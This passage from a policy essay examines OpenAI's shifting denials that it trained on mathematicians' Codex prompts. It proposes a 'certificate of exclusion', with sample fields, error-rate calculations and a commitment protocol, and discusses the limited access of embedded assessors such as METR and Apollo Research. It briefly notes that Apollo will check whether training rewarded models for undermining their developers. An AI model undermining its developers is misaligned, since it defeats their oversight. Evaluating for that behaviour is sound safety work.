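| Thom, August 2026 | Private email to two researchers | A one-line denial | Whether the denial covered training |
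| Buckmaster, 6 September 2026 | Phone call | The model did not look up user data | Training |
| Buckmaster, from 9 September 2026 | Through the press | A categorical denial for two months of Codex prompts | His earlier drafts |
| Alpöge | No individual question on record | Only the joint statement of 8 September | His own sessions |

OpenAI's staff have been more open about access than about training. According to TNW, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on high-security computers without live web access. This fits the idea that a company answers questions when it can check the answers. OpenAI knows where it ran the agents but may not know which unlinked conversations are in a dataset.

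The change from "cannot rule out" on 8 September to "impossible" on 9 September is harder to explain. If someone investigated in between, "cannot rule out" meant that nobody had checked, and other users could ask for the same investigation. If the certainty came from the date OpenAI froze its data, that date would also rule out every other user's prompts from those two months, including Alpöge's, and OpenAI could have said so without looking at anyone's account.

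OpenAI's failure to do so is weak evidence that the denial rested on something specific to Buckmaster, such as his settings. But journalists were asking about Buckmaster, and a spokesperson may have just answered their question. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) calls the statement of 8 September the company's "initial account", which suggests that a later one replaced it, but none has done so for the older drafts or for Alpöge.

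Thom's case shows that an answer to one user can also undermine an answer to another. He received a flat denial in August and challenged it publicly only after OpenAI gave a more cautious answer about Buckmaster and Alpöge. That answer made Thom distrust the company, but Alpöge gave OpenAI "props" for "straight coming clean".

The replies to Thom and to the pair could both be honest, because they concern different models and OpenAI may have frozen the data for the August result before Thom's conversations began. If Sellke was relying on a freeze date, OpenAI could tell Thom that date without searching for his chats or identifying any record. Its silence about the date is therefore more informative than its silence about whether a dataset contains one of his masked conversations.

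## What a certificate of exclusion would have to contain

OpenAI answered the mathematicians by email, by phone and through the press, in different terms each time and without evidence. A certificate of exclusion would be a standard document, signed by an identified body, stating that a company did not use certain data in a certain model and setting out the evidence and its limits. No AI company appears to have issued one to a user. The table shows an example with imaginary figures for Mara Lindqvist, the imaginary mathematician who asked a chatbot about Lemma 4.

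| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No direct inclusion. Separate result for derived inclusion. No conclusion on run-time access or influence |
| Model | The weights with hash 7f3a…, their two ancestors, three reward models and the model that wrote the synthetic data |
| Data and matching rule | 14 conversations, 41,000 tokens. Five shared passages of 32 tokens count as a match, after masking names and leaving out published text |
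| Dates | Conversations: 3 March to 20 May. Last data freeze: 2 June. Signature: 9 October |
| Evidence | Full search of nine datasets and the logs of every training job. Outside the search: copies at annotation firms |
| Chance of error | The search found 300 of 300 masked test conversations and 120 of 300 rewritten ones |
| Signer | A named firm and lead assessor, with their ties to the company and their terms of access |
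| Payment | A fixed fee, whatever the result, from a fund that all developers pay into |
| Void if | Another dataset, ancestor or training job comes to light, or the model's hash differs |
| Remedy | A new examination by another firm, access to the evidence file, and a fixed sum in compensation |

The signer has to treat each sense of exclusion separately, because the same search can provide much stronger evidence for one than for another. Suppose the company trained directly on one in five conversations like Lindqvist's. The search found all 300 masked test conversations, so the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such copies. If it finds no match for her text, the probability of direct inclusion falls from 20% to at most about 0.25%. But the search missed 60% of the rewritten conversations, so if the probability of derived inclusion was also 20% beforehand, finding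 no match lowers it only to about 13%.

Both figures assume that the company handed over every dataset in full. If each of the nine datasets had an independent 2% chance of being incomplete, the chance that at least one was incomplete would be about 17%. An assessor can only estimate that 2%, but leaving the estimate out would make the certificate look far more reliable than it is.

The certificate identifies the model by a hash of its weights because a product name can cover several models. A certificate issued for "ChatGPT" would go out of date whenever OpenAI replaced the model behind it. Finished weights do not change, so a certificate tied to their hash never needs to expire.

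New evidence could still void the certificate. Shen and colleagues suggest that consumers, data workers or vendors who know that part of a company's disclosures is wrong may have to push for a check. The signer should therefore be willing to receive such reports and reopen the examination.

The certificate should name Lindqvist as someone entitled to rely on it, because people who rely on an audit often cannot sue the auditor. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had bought shares on the strength of its accounts. Fixed compensation would also spare Lindqvist from proving what a lost theorem was worth. If the sum were $100,000 and 0.25% of certificates were false, it would cost at most $250 per certificate on average, which a signer who believed the stated error rate could afford.

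### Five grades of certificate

| Basis of the certificate | What it establishes | What the company has to provide | Cost | Possible for a finished run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | That the company made a definite claim, which others may later disprove | A named signatory and defined terms | Little beyond an internal check | Yes |
| Audited access logs and data cut-offs | No run-time access by the logged routes. For conversations after every cut-off, no inclusion or influence either | Logs, and a freeze date for each stage and ancestor | Probably days or weeks of an assessor's time | Yes, if the records survive |
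| Independent search of the training data | No recognisable copy in the datasets searched. Weaker evidence against derived inclusion | All datasets in the lineage, and records that tie them to the run | Probably months to set up, then hours per user | Yes, if the datasets survive |
| Cryptographic exclusion proof | No direct inclusion under the matching rule, in the runs it covers | Records from the first training step, and an inspector's access to the data and program | 11 to 24% more training time with attested hardware, far more with zero-knowledge proofs | No |
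| Retraining without the data | No inclusion or influence in the new model, if its whole lineage is clean | The remaining data, the training program and a clean starting point | From one late stage to the whole of training | Only for a replacement model |

A lower row is not always better. If a conversation took place after the last data freeze, the dates are stronger evidence than any search. The dates prove nothing about earlier conversations, for which a search is the best evidence available once the run has finished.

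One recent assessment gives a rough idea of how much work a search could take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. If a training-data search took as long to set up, few users could pay for one alone, but 1,000 users sharing the setup would each pay for about an hour of work.

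### Existing schemes and their objects

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, runs the existing scheme closest in subject to a certificate of exclusion. It certifies AI models whose developers had a licence or some other right to all the copyrighted work they trained on. Certification relies mainly on the developers' own written account of their data and record-keeping. Because the scheme certifies permission rather than exclusion, a model trained on Buckmaster's drafts could in principle qualify if OpenAI's terms allowed that training.

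ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. An accredited auditor checks whether the organisation has suitable policies and follows them, including policies for recording where its data came from. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The auditor certifies the management system and not the contents of any dataset, so a certified company can still be unable to find one unlinked conversation.

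Accountants offer two levels of assurance on a company's claims. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for instance that a report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they noticed nothing to suggest that the report is wrong.

At both levels, auditors usually test samples and disregard errors too small to matter to readers. This works badly for a single draft, which is a negligible part of the dataset but the whole subject of the certificate. An auditor who drew 10,000 records at random from a billion would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a particular conversation. Another accounting service, agreed-upon procedures, fits better. The accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For example, the accountant could report, "We searched these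 nine datasets by this rule and found no match," and another firm could repeat the search.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both how developers build a system and what the system does. A certificate of exclusion also needs two kinds of evidence. A search of the datasets shows what they contain, but only an examination of the training process can show that the company used no other datasets.

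### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have recently given outsiders access that could support such an examination. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

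Neither company has asked anyone to look for users' conversations in its training data. METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about the speed of research. The access given to OpenAI's four assessors can include training data, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but they are all studying whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. Apollo Research, for example, will receive "relevant training data" to check whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. METR will see the model's attempts at problems in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and could look for problems based on a user's lemma, but that is outside its stated task.

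The access is also narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes the same point about its own six weeks there. OpenAI decides on each request for further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

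The companies' rights to redact vary from one agreement to the next, even when the same two organisations are involved:

- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their METR review or redact any part of it. It did neither.
- Under the terms that Anthropic announced that month, it has no veto. It can redact only certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian account of the agreement.
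- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR began that work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the broader terms.

Because "METR assessed it" could mean any of these arrangements, the certificate should state the assessor's terms. Transluce plans to do this with AEF-1, a published standard for the conditions under which evaluators work.

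Two of OpenAI's conditions would cause particular trouble for the mathematicians. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under the same rule, an assessor who learned the date of a data freeze from an engineer could not include it in a certificate until OpenAI formally attested to it or the assessor found it in the records.

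### Can a dependent assessor sign?

Critics doubt that assessors who need a company's permission can hold it to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

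The companies have taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in it, and METR and Transluce took no payment, although the companies supplied computing. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

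An assessor's dependence on the company does less harm when someone else can repeat the work. METR had to weigh evidence with several plausible readings, so its judgement mattered a great deal. A search for fixed passages in a fixed dataset should give the same result whoever runs it, and once one firm had set it up, a second could check it in an afternoon. Repeating the search does not help if the company gave both firms the same incomplete data, so the user or a regulator should choose the assessor from an approved list. The company should be unable to end the examination early, and the assessor should be free to report any dataset the company withheld.

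### Other users' chats and the company's secrets

An assessor can search a company's training data without reading millions of other people's conversations. The assessor can run a program on the company's machines that reports only the number of matching passages in each dataset, then read only the records that match. Checking that the datasets are complete requires wider access, but mostly to job logs and file lists.

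The data should stay on those machines, because attackers target assessors too. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An assessor who kept copies of several companies' training data would be a much more attractive target.

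Trade secrets have already limited what the public can learn from an embedded assessment. After METR's report, a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help other developers, but acknowledged that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify refusing to share it confidentially with a committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

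A certificate of exclusion should be easier to publish than METR's report. METR's conclusions were about the company's research, so the evidence for them was secret. A certificate can consist of a verdict, some dates, hashes, a matching rule and an error rate, from which a competitor would learn little about how to train a model. The model's lineage is more sensitive, but hashes can identify its ancestors without describing them. The company and the assessor should agree before the work starts that none of these entries can be redacted. A regulator or court could receive the full evidence in confidence, as Byrne proposes for the committee.

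### What an assessor could still certify about Buckmaster

Suppose that OpenAI has kept the datasets, checkpoints and job logs behind the Navier–Stokes run, and lets in an assessor on suitable terms. The examination could go as follows:

1. The assessor lists every model that took part: both versions of the internal model, the model behind Codex, and GPT‑6 Astra, which formalised the proof. Their ancestors, reward models and teachers go on the list too.
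2. Buckmaster supplies his Codex sessions, including the replies and project files, and Alpöge does the same if he wishes. OpenAI's records show which plans and settings applied on each date.
3. The assessor dates each dataset. OpenAI has not mentioned any published commitments, so the dates have to come from storage logs and backups. If OpenAI rented the machines, the cloud provider's records would be better evidence, because OpenAI could not easily alter them.
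4. The assessor compares the amount of data listed with the amount used. A run of 250,000 steps with four million tokens each uses a trillion tokens. If the listed data, counting repeats, came to 40,000 fewer, a long coding session could account for the gap.
5. A program searches every dataset that OpenAI froze after the first session, looking for passages that the pair left out of their published papers.
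6. The assessor picks out synthetic examples, reinforcement learning problems and ratings that concern fluid equations, and traces each to its source.

An exact match in step 4 would show that nobody added text to the run, but it would not reveal whether someone had swapped one text for another of the same length. Rerunning segments of the training run between checkpoints could expose large swaps, but probably not the swap of a single conversation.

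For sessions later than every freeze date, the assessor could certify that there was no direct inclusion, derived inclusion or influence, provided the dates are right. If OpenAI's denial rests on such dates, others could then check its two-month window. For older sessions, the assessor could give something close to reasonable assurance that the datasets held no recognisable copy, and limited assurance on derived inclusion, but the assessor could not reach a conclusion on influence. Records of the agents' network connections from 1 to 5 September could support a separate finding on run-time access.

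If the search found a match, the assessor would have to tell Buckmaster and say whether his settings had allowed OpenAI to train on that session. A third result, "unable to determine", is necessary when a dataset is missing, because users would otherwise take silence as a sign of inclusion.

If OpenAI has deleted the datasets, steps 4 to 6 are largely impossible. The assessor could still examine the dates, the account settings and the access records, which might be enough for August but not for the previous winter.

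### From a registered draft to a certificate

For a future run, the company and the user can prepare the evidence in advance. Lindqvist's next draft, *x*, could go through these steps:

1. Before uploading the draft, her software picks a long random number *r* and publishes the code *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *x*) in a public register that records the date. The code does not reveal the draft.
2. When she uploads the draft, the chatbot's server returns a signed receipt with the hash of the session, the time, her type of account and her training setting.
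3. Each week, the company publishes a commitment to the raw usage data it has received, before any program masks or rewrites it.
4. When the company freezes a dataset, it publishes a commitment to that too. It also keeps a record of which program made each training example, and from which raw records.
5. The assessor sends several hundred artificial conversations through ordinary accounts, to measure later how many the search misses. Since Luck and colleagues warn against reusing audit data that a company has seen, the assessor writes new ones for every run.
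6. The company trains the model on attested hardware, using only the committed datasets, and publishes the signed hash of the weights. It does the same for reward models and teachers.
7. Only after the company has published that hash does Lindqvist give the assessor *x*, *r* and her receipt. The assessor recomputes *c* and compares it with the register.
8. The search program runs on the company's premises, again on attested hardware, so the company does not see the draft. It applies a matching rule that the assessor published before the freeze.
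9. The assessor signs the certificate, publishes its hash and deposits the evidence with a custodian, so that another firm can repeat the search.

The registration proves that the draft existed on that date and that Lindqvist has not since added lines from somebody else's published proof. It does not prove that she wrote it or had the idea first. She also has to keep the exact file. The receipt would settle which plan and settings applied, a question that remains open in Buckmaster's case.

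Derived inclusion is still the hardest part. The records from step 4 let the assessor follow Lindqvist's draft from the raw data into any summary or exercise made from it. They do not cover an employee who reads the draft and writes a similar problem from memory.

Step 6 accounts for most of the expense. A company that completed all the other steps could still offer a certificate based on an independent search, with commitments that made the dates much harder to dispute. The public register would be simple to run, and Liu and Sharma have already built a website where developers can post certificates for their training runs.

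The register should not reveal whose draft each code represents. If the company could tell, it might leave registered drafts out of training and use everyone else's, and the certificates would then not show how it treats users who haven't registered drafts.
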